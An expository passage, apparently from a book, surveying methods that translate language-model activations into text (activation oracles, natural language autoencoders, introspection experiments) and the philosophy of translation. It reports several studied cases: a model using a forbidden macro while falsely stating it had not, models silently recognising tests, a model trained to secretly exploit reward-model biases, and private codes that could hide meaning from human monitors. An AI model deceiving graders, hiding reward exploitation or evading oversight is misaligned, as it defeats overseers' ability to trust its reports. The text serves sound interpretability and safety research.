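LatentQA, a method from Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. For example, researchers might instruct a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and pair them with the question "How does the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". The model being trained sees the activations but not the instruction.

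Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to many kinds of question. They put placeholder tokens in the question and add an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own state *h* at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 10), the new state is (3, 9). The oracle then generates an answer in ordinary text. Its training data of about a million examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about the text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations.

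The researchers then tested it on models with something to hide. Accuracy was as follows:

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that a model hints at but never writes | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using internal states |
| An instruction that reached the model in encoded form | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using internal states |
| Facts about invented people, in open models | About 14% | About 5% without training |

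The researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name her favourite food. Using invented people makes it harder for the oracle to pass by guessing from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that.

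An accuracy of 14 per cent is low, but the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 per cent. It isn't clear how much information the models' internal states contained. The models did well on open-ended questions about the facts, but barely better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. On a related dataset, ordinary linear probes reached only 25 per cent.

Oracles often give confident answers that are only guesses. Researchers at Anthropic trained their own and found that rewording the question shifted scores by about 10 per cent. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA's released code and checkpoint did not reproduce the method, though Karvonen and colleagues got good results by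 training on its data.

Human vocabulary enters during the search, through the answers in the training data and through each question. An oracle can combine familiar words in new ways, but its training data contains no correct answers about concepts that people lack. It can also guess from the wording of a question such as "Is this about food?"

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder can be trained without correct answers, and it uses English in place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes its two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study.

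The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's vector, along with a request to describe it, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, must reproduce the activation from those passages alone. The verbaliser learns by trial and error to write text that leads to a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the text.

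The score is the fraction of variance explained. It compares the squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

For example, the activations (4, 2) and (2, 4) have an average of (3, 3). Guessing that average gives a squared error of 2 for each activation. If the round trip returns (3.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 3.5), the squared error is 0.5 for each, and the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

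Before the round-trip training, the researchers trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This first step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though the score went up.

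The two networks could therefore have developed their own code, as players in a signalling game do, without the score showing it. Human vocabulary enters through the summaries before the search and through the penalty during it. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce "unknown biases".

The finished explanations don't seem to depend on a hidden code, because the score dropped only slightly when the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructor must be relying mostly on their meaning, so a few hundred words of ordinary language can capture most of the variation in these activations. This is some of the best evidence that a model's states are largely translatable, but it covers one layer of each model and doesn't establish that each sentence is true.

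Many of the sentences are false. One explanation of a passage about Korean history mentioned a particular historical record that the passage didn't. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Šekrst and Geld argue that the round trip tests whether a text identifies an activation, which it can do without describing the activation correctly.

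Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the explanation of its state at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and made similar changes to related words. They then turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The second line ended in the new rhyme about half the time.

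In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and changed the state to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers. This question would have to be settled to produce Chalmers's log, because "believes that even numbers earn a reward" and "has read that even numbers earn a reward" are different entries.

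### What the explanations have revealed

Anthropic used these autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and reported one result in the system card for Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The explanations described that line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model had not written anything about misleading one.

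The explanations also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. On ten of 16 sets of tests, explanations referred to being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model's own text never mentioned it. The rate fell, as expected, when the researchers made prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state tracking only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

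Sometimes the explanations contained an idea that nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the explanations mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. This is good evidence that the method can find unexpected content, though "the user is Russian" is a familiar idea.

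*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this more systematically on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when reading explanations of a few of its own activations than when reading the document itself. Its activations therefore contained information that it did not use well when asked directly.

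The mapping also seems fairly stable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder for one model works almost as well on lightly retrained versions of it. The paper also uses word analogies to show that the mapping preserves some of the ways meanings combine.

One success is harder to interpret because the verbaliser's output may reflect its own training as well as the activation. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented study of biases in the systems that score AI answers, and then trained it to exploit those biases secretly. Automated investigators with a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder yielded features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. However, the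 verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it had already learned about the invented study.

The round trip loses between a fifth and two fifths of the variance in an activation, and this lost part is the obvious place to look for content that English doesn't express. It may also contain noise, or ordinary details that didn't fit into a short text. The researchers mention that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods can detect.

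### How each method would treat an unfamiliar concept

If a language model had a state like the one in the dairy's network, which sorted cheeses in a way that no available description captured, the methods would probably give different results.

| Method | When human words enter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Before the search | Nothing, because nobody could label the examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | After the search | A direction whose labels all predict its activity badly |
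| Activation oracle | During training and in each question | The nearest familiar answer, given confidently |
| Natural language autoencoder | Before and during the search | A loose description, from which the reconstructor can't recover that part of the state |

A badly labelled direction from a sparse autoencoder could also be a mixture of several ordinary concepts. Researchers would have to test it, as they did with AlphaZero's concepts, before calling it a discovery.

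### Asking the model itself

A language model already writes English, so it might be able to translate its own internal states. Researchers usually don't know what the correct report would be, but they can get around this by putting a known state into the model.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind on Claude models from 2025 and earlier. To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it answered. He counted an answer as a success only if, before mentioning the concept, the model said that it noticed something, and it then named the concept correctly.

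Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The vectors didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so its reports of injections weren't simply a bias towards saying yes. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

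Later studies distinguished detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts and two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Notices an injection | Notices and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
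| Llama 3.1 405B, best layers | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The absence of false alarms in 30 trials is impressive, but it is still compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did recover some information about the injected concept, up to 1.66 bits, which is about enough to narrow ten equally likely concepts down to three.

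A model can also name an injected concept with little introspection. In an example from *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), researchers injected "lightning" into two models and supplied the beginning of the answer, including the "Yes", up to "The thought is about the word". Both models ranked "lightning" first as the next word, whereas without the injection it ranked below 18,000th. An injection that simply makes a model more likely to say "lightning" is enough to complete that sentence.

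Even when models notice an injected concept, they may only be reacting to something odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. The models still couldn't tell injected concepts from manipulated prompts when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

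*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an injection pushes Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, towards answering "yes" almost equally whatever the question, so its yes-or-no answers show nothing about introspection. The same study trained small models to say which sentence researchers had disturbed, which suggests that the ability can be taught. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also asked for the disturbance's position instead of a description of it, and presented evidence that the answer isn't a direct translation of the disturbance.

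Larger models probably have some access to their own states, but it is narrow and unreliable. Noticing a strong, artificial disturbance is a much more limited ability than describing the states that normally produce an answer.

### Why a model's own opinion is weak evidence

People sometimes quote a chatbot's answer to whether it thinks in its own language. But its training data includes a great deal about vectors, inner speech and thinking machines, and the model could generate a fluent yes or no from that material alone. Lindsey requires a report to depend on the state it describes. A model's statement that it is a transformer is correct, but may only repeat its training data. "I think in vectors" could likewise be true without being evidence about the model's internal states.

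Later training also affects the reply. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected far more injections after the researchers removed the direction linked to refusing requests, and they suspect that training had taught it to deny having thoughts. In trials where models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that "yes" had often become 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, before later layers suppressed it. A denial may therefore reflect what a company trained its model to say, and a model trained differently may agree just as readily.

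None of these experiments tests whether a model can report the format of its states. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it left out the method that researchers found inside it, and whether it works in words is a harder question. Its reply will be in English either way, because the user asked for English. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asks people to check its self-reports against evidence from its internal states, which is good advice but also something a model can learn to say.

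A better experiment would change the format of a model's internal states and test whether its reports change to match. In a model that reasons in latent steps, researchers could sometimes replace a state that blends two categories with one that stands for a single word, then ask the model which kind it had just used. They would need to keep the final answer the same so that the model couldn't infer the change from its own output. If its reports matched the changes, they would start to count as evidence about how it thinks.

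## How to tell a correct translation from one that merely fits

Methods for translating activations into words always produce some description, and it often fits the evidence. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine, whose general approach to translation Davidson adopted, explained why a good fit may not be enough to show that a translation is correct.

Quine's example is a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a short stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" could mean either. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate "is the same as". If she takes it to mean "belongs to the same animal as",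 the answers fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concluded that she could write rival translation manuals, each consistent with everything people say, and that no fact makes one of them the correct one.

Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the linguist should look at how words combine. A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, so if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", people should be willing to say "white gavagai" when they see one. If they refuse, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". A defender of the "rabbit part" translation can answer that the word for "white" means "part of a white animal". This works, but each such repair makes the translation manual more complicated.

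Researchers who study a network have evidence that Quine's linguist lacks. They can read every number in the network, change one word and rerun a conversation, or alter the network's state halfway through. Quine already let the linguist know what people would say in any circumstances, so reruns add little. The new evidence is how the network gets from the input to the answer. Quine held that even the whole truth about nature would not settle which translation is correct, and a very small machine is enough to show how far that holds.

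### Two manuals for two bits

A greenhouse controller stores two bits, one from a thermometer and one from a moisture sensor. Manual A translates the bits as "hot" and "wet". Manual B translates them as "hot" and "whether the two agree". The two agree if the greenhouse is both hot and wet, or neither.

| Bits | Manual A | Manual B |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Hot, wet | Hot, agree |
| 10 | Hot, not wet | Hot, don't agree |
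| 01 | Not hot, wet | Not hot, don't agree |
| 00 | Not hot, not wet | Not hot, agree |

Anyone who has the answers from one translation manual can work out the answers from the other, so a test that measures only how much information a translation recovers gives no reason to prefer either manual.

Interventions alone don't settle which translation is correct. Suppose the sprinkler runs whenever the second bit is 0. In manual A's terms, it runs when the greenhouse isn't wet; in manual B's, it runs when the greenhouse is hot and the two bits don't agree, or when it isn't hot and they do. Both rules correctly predict what happens after any change to the bits. The manuals also differ on how to change one thing and leave the rest alone. To change only the temperature, a user of manual A flips the first bit, but a user of manual B has to flip both, because flipping only one would also change whether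 they agree.

How the controller uses the bits gives better grounds for choosing between the manuals. The sprinkler's only wire comes from the second bit. Manual A explains why cutting the first bit's wires never affects the sprinkler. On manual B, the sprinkler combines two facts in exactly the way that makes the temperature cancel out, which would be an odd coincidence. Manual A also accounts for mistakes better. If the thermometer fails on a hot, wet day and the bits become 01, there is one error under manual A but two under manual B, although only one part is broken.

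This advantage depends on the rest of the machine. An alarm that goes off when the bits differ would be a reason to prefer manual B. If half the controller used the bits as one manual describes and half as the other does, there would be little reason to insist that only one manual was right.

If wet soil in this greenhouse is always dark, the way the system uses a term also can't show whether it means "wet" or "dark". A researcher can tell the two apart by bringing in some dry, dark soil. But no experiment will distinguish "wet" from "not dry", so it is sensible to conclude that these translations don't differ.

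Researchers had to choose between two translations of how Othello-GPT represents the board. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that early evidence suggested a non-linear representation, because a probe for "black" and "white" needed curved boundaries. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found in 2023 that linear probes work well if they test whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "black" into "mine" and back, so the two descriptions carry the same information. Pushing the activations along the "mine" directions also changed which moves the model predicted. "Mine" and "theirs" are therefore the better translation of what this network tracks.

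### Matching beliefs instead of words

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed a formal criterion for translating the messages networks send each other. The networks exchanged lists of numbers while playing games, such as getting two cars across a junction when neither driver can see the other. People played the same games in English. Because nobody spoke both languages, the researchers counted a message and a phrase as having the same meaning if they led a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

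Let *x* be a possible situation, *z* the network's message and *z*′ an English phrase. A listener works out how probable each situation is from how often speakers use the message in it. The distance between the message and the phrase is

$$q(z,z')=\text{average of}\ \sum_x p(x\mid z)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid z)}{p(x\mid z')}$$

where the average runs over what the listener might already know. It is zero if the beliefs always match, and the best translation is the phrase with the smallest distance.

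In one of their examples, one language has a separate name for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The first language's word for the hexagon makes a listener certain of the shape. "Many" leaves two shapes equally likely, so its distance from that word is log 2, or about 0.69. "Few" rules the hexagon out, so its distance is infinite. Under the criterion, "many" is the translation because its distance is smaller.

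But suppose the listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The hexagon is large, and "few" covers only a large shape, while "many" also covers a small one. A translator who cares only about the listener pulling the right lever should then choose "few", even though it is false. Andreas and colleagues want people to understand the network, so they accept some loss of performance so that listeners form true beliefs. They also prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the distance is at most *D*, the expected reward falls by no more than √(2*D*). A distance of 0.02 therefore limits the loss to 0.2, but at 0.69 the limit exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible loss.

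In the driving game, a listener used a translated message to guess which of two situations the speaker was in. A computer model of a human listener guessed right 57 per cent of the time when network messages were translated into English using this criterion, compared with 45 per cent when the translation was whichever phrase people used most often in the same situations. With messages from people, it guessed right 77 per cent of the time. So the criterion helped, but the translation lost much of the meaning.

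The criterion doesn't answer Quine, because "rabbit" and "attached rabbit part" lead to the same beliefs about what is in the field. It likewise gives both manuals in the greenhouse a distance of zero for each complete state. But unlike a method that only returns the nearest phrase, it can show that the fit is poor. If even the best English phrase is far from a message, English may lack a word for it.

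### Translation without paired texts

Andreas and colleagues could list the situations in their games, but a biologist who records sperm whales often doesn't know what a whale is responding to. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise asked when translation is possible in such a case. They start with a limited family of candidate translators and a model of which English texts are plausible, and choose the translator whose output is most plausible. Davidson's interpreter does something similar by assuming that speakers are mostly right.

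This can work because a wrong translator usually produces nonsense eventually. Suppose a mistake about one whale sound makes a text absurd 20 per cent of the time. If the sound occurs in five texts, the probability that the mistake goes unnoticed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If it occurs in 50, the probability is about one in 70,000. Mistakes about common sounds therefore disappear as recordings accumulate, but mistakes about rare ones can remain. The paper proves a lower limit on errors by constructing many ambiguities that each affect only a few texts and showing that a constant fraction of them survives. Errors also become rarer as the language gets more complex, which is encouraging for translating whale sounds and probably for translating activations.

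In *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) suggest a way to check a translator of animal communication using only its English output. They translate a conversation one turn at a time, so that the translator can't invent a story to connect the turns. Then they test whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. In trials on constructed languages and human languages with little data, the resulting score correlated well with standard scores based on known translations.

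Researchers could run the same test on activations. They would describe the model's state at each of ten points in a conversation, with each description written separately, and ask a reader to put the descriptions in order. If the reader succeeded, that would show that the descriptions preserve something about how the states follow one another. This would be weaker evidence than it is for whales, because a method that merely repeated the text the model had read would pass easily.

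### When too many manuals fit

To test a hypothesis about how a network works, researchers often pair parts of its state with the variables of a simple procedure. They swap one of those parts between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. The pairing usually involves only a rotation of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible mapping is allowed, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every procedure that solves a task fits every network that solves it.

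Their experiments went further and used networks that couldn't do the tasks they were given. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply "Juana". The procedure's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With flexible mappings, swaps worked 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights. Those models weren't following this procedure or any other, so the procedure must have come from the mapping, much as it came from Putnam's definitions in the case of his rock.

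It helps to restrict the kind of mapping allowed and to test it on new cases. A mapping limited to rotation tracked the model's real ability much more closely than a flexible one did. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the rotation approached a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. A flexible mapping also failed on names it hadn't seen. In the greenhouse example, a rule against curved boundaries would exclude manual B, because no straight line through the four states separates "agree" from "don't agree".

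The restriction to straight lines assumes that networks store information linearly, which can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but reports no known case in a large language model trained on ordinary text. The assumption is therefore reasonable for language models, though a method that relies on it will miss any exceptions.

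Many different readings can fit even a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every part, and they found 85 parts that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of some 45,500 readings. They also started from just two procedures for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every swap test.

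The count includes some weak rivals, because a part that can compute XOR on its own may not be what computes it in the whole network. The results also support looking at how a system uses its states. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A state that has to serve more purposes can be read in fewer ways. But larger hidden layers raised the median number of explanations from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five.

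Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to control a network. Finding out which concepts the network uses takes more, because two explanations that are equally useful for control may attribute different concepts to it.

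Methods used on real language models have the same problem:

- Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), changed only the random starting weights of their autoencoders. In a dictionary of about 131,000 directions for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent appeared again with a different start.
- Thomas Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), found that automatic labels scored about as well for untrained transformers as for trained ones. An untrained network still passes on which words it received, so a label can describe the input without describing anything the network learned.
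- Braun computed steering directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The directions differed but worked about equally well, so a successful intervention doesn't single out one direction as the concept.

### What a round trip leaves open

A natural language autoencoder passes its test if a second network can rebuild the activation from the description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that this score can't show that the words have their usual meanings. Let *V* turn activations into text and *R* turn text back into activations. Now take any reversible rule σ for rewriting texts, such as one that exchanges "hot" and "cold" everywhere, and let the second network undo it:

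$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

The rebuilt activations and every score based on them stay the same, but a person who reads the text now believes the opposite about the temperature. Training on English summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely, but it doesn't prevent less systematic errors. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that started out writing implausible descriptions reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard one. Judges found 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the standard one's.

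Šekrst and Geld explain how a false claim can survive even when the code does not change. A description might attribute a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the state. If so, replacing the claim about softening with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would barely change the score. One could distinguish the two claims by strengthening the state and checking whether the model delivers bad news more gently.

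Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from real descriptions. The reader sees a description of one activation and nine short accounts of the conversation it came from. One account is true, and each of the others changes one or two claims, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one. Some false accounts can be spotted without the right description, so he first measured the reader's score with a description of a different activation. If that baseline is 0.60 and the reader scores 0.65 with the right description, the reader has closed 12.5 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

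A language model closed 92 to 100 per cent of the gap when it read the conversation itself, but only 12 per cent when it read descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25 per cent with descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's. Readers used the descriptions much more successfully to pick out which conversation each belonged to, closing 58 to 74 per cent of the gap for Qwen. The descriptions therefore convey the topic fairly well but the details poorly. A private code between the describer and the reconstructor doesn't seem to be the main reason, because for Qwen a reconstructor that had never trained with the describer separated true accounts from false ones just as well.

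### Does a description add anything to the input?

A description can also be true but give us no information about the model. If a model has read a sentence about Japan, a reader of its activations might recover the word "Japan" and supply "yen" from the reader's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this by asking for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and comparing readers of activations with a copy of the same model that saw only the original text.

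| What answered the questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A reader trained on activations with LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another prompt without training | 38% | 27% |
| The text alone | 64% | 68% |

So on average, the activations added nothing. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then used the reconstructed text to answer the questions. For most questions, this worked about as well as the LatentQA reader.

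They then used biographies of invented people, like those in the tests of activation oracles. The model under study had learned the biographies, but neither method recovered any facts when both the names and the attributes were made up. When they reversed the roles, so that only the reader knew the biographies, the LatentQA reader gave the answer in the biography 12 to 45 per cent of the time. A faithful translation would not have contained these answers, because the model under study had never learned them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains some of the matches, but probably not the higher scores.

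The activation oracles did recover some facts of this kind, so such methods can reveal what a model knows. But their reliability depends heavily on how researchers train them.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations revealed something about the model, but nothing that the text lacked. The descriptions helped Qwen more than the documents did, but Claude Opus 4.8 identified a writer's native language much better still from the essay alone. Denamganaï proves that if a conversation determines a fact, an activation can't contain more information about that fact than the conversation does, and a description can't contain more than the activation.

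A better test is therefore whether the description reveals something the text doesn't settle, such as why the model gave its answer. In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If it chose the wrong answer, they removed the square and checked whether its answer changed. They then asked a judge to work out from the description whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores rose early in the autoencoder's training but didn't improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds. In a similar experiment by Denamganaï, a linear probe could detect a hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

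After the first 100 rounds of training, some descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Information that matters to a person may not help much to rebuild the activation.

### Six tests, in order

Suppose a method finds a direction in a programming assistant and labels it "the user is a beginner". No single test can prove that label correct, but researchers can rule out most of the ways it could be wrong by running the tests in this order.

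| Test | How to apply it here | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Predict where the direction will be active in new conversations, including some with experts who write like beginners | The label fits more than the examples that suggested it |
| Intervention | Strengthen the direction when the user is an expert, and check whether explanations become simpler while the code stays correct | The model uses the state roughly as the label implies |
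| Round trip | Rebuild the activation from its full description, put it back and compare the model's answers | The description contains enough information to stand in for the state in these tasks |
| Controls | Repeat the tests with untrained weights, shuffled labels, activations from other conversations and a reader that sees only the text | The result depends on what this model learned |
| Agreement between methods | Look for the same concept with another method and another random seed | The label is not a quirk of one method |
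| Untranslated remainder | Swap activations that have the same description and see whether the answers change | If they don't, the description covers what the model uses in these tasks |

Held-out prediction comes first because it takes little compute and eliminates many labels. The new conversations have to separate properties that usually occur together, as the dry, dark soil did in the greenhouse. Otherwise the labels "beginner" and "writes short questions" will both pass the test.

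The controls need their own baselines. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares each rebuilt activation with the wrong activations as well as the right one, and rescales the score so that the average similarity to the wrong ones is zero. If mismatched pairs average 0.70, a similarity of 0.85 is only halfway from chance to perfect. For methods that rank phrases, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* keeps the list of phrases fixed, substitutes an activation from another text, and checks that the ranking changes.

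Agreement between two methods is weak evidence for a translation if the methods share a source of error. Two autoencoders that both learned from Claude's summaries might both produce "beginner" because the summaries used that word. A sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder make a better pair, since the first finds features before they are described in human words, while the second uses human words from the start.

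Two labels may still pass every test. If they predict different behaviour in a case nobody has tried, researchers should try it. If they predict the same behaviour in every possible case, choosing between them is like choosing between "wet" and "not dry", and Quine is right that nothing in the machine determines which is correct. This indeterminacy is harmless here because it gives no reason to think the machine has a concept that people lack.

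A translation can fit a model's activations and still leave out something the model uses. Suppose a method translates the activations from two conversations as "a beginner asks about loops", but the assistant recommends different exercises in each. If swapping the activations also swaps the recommendations, the model is using something the description left out. The missing part may be ordinary, such as the programming language, so the next step is to ask for longer descriptions and use several methods. If the descriptions still don't explain the difference, and the same part of the activations affects the assistant's choices in new conversations, researchers can try to teach people the distinction from examples, as they did with AlphaZero's chess concepts.
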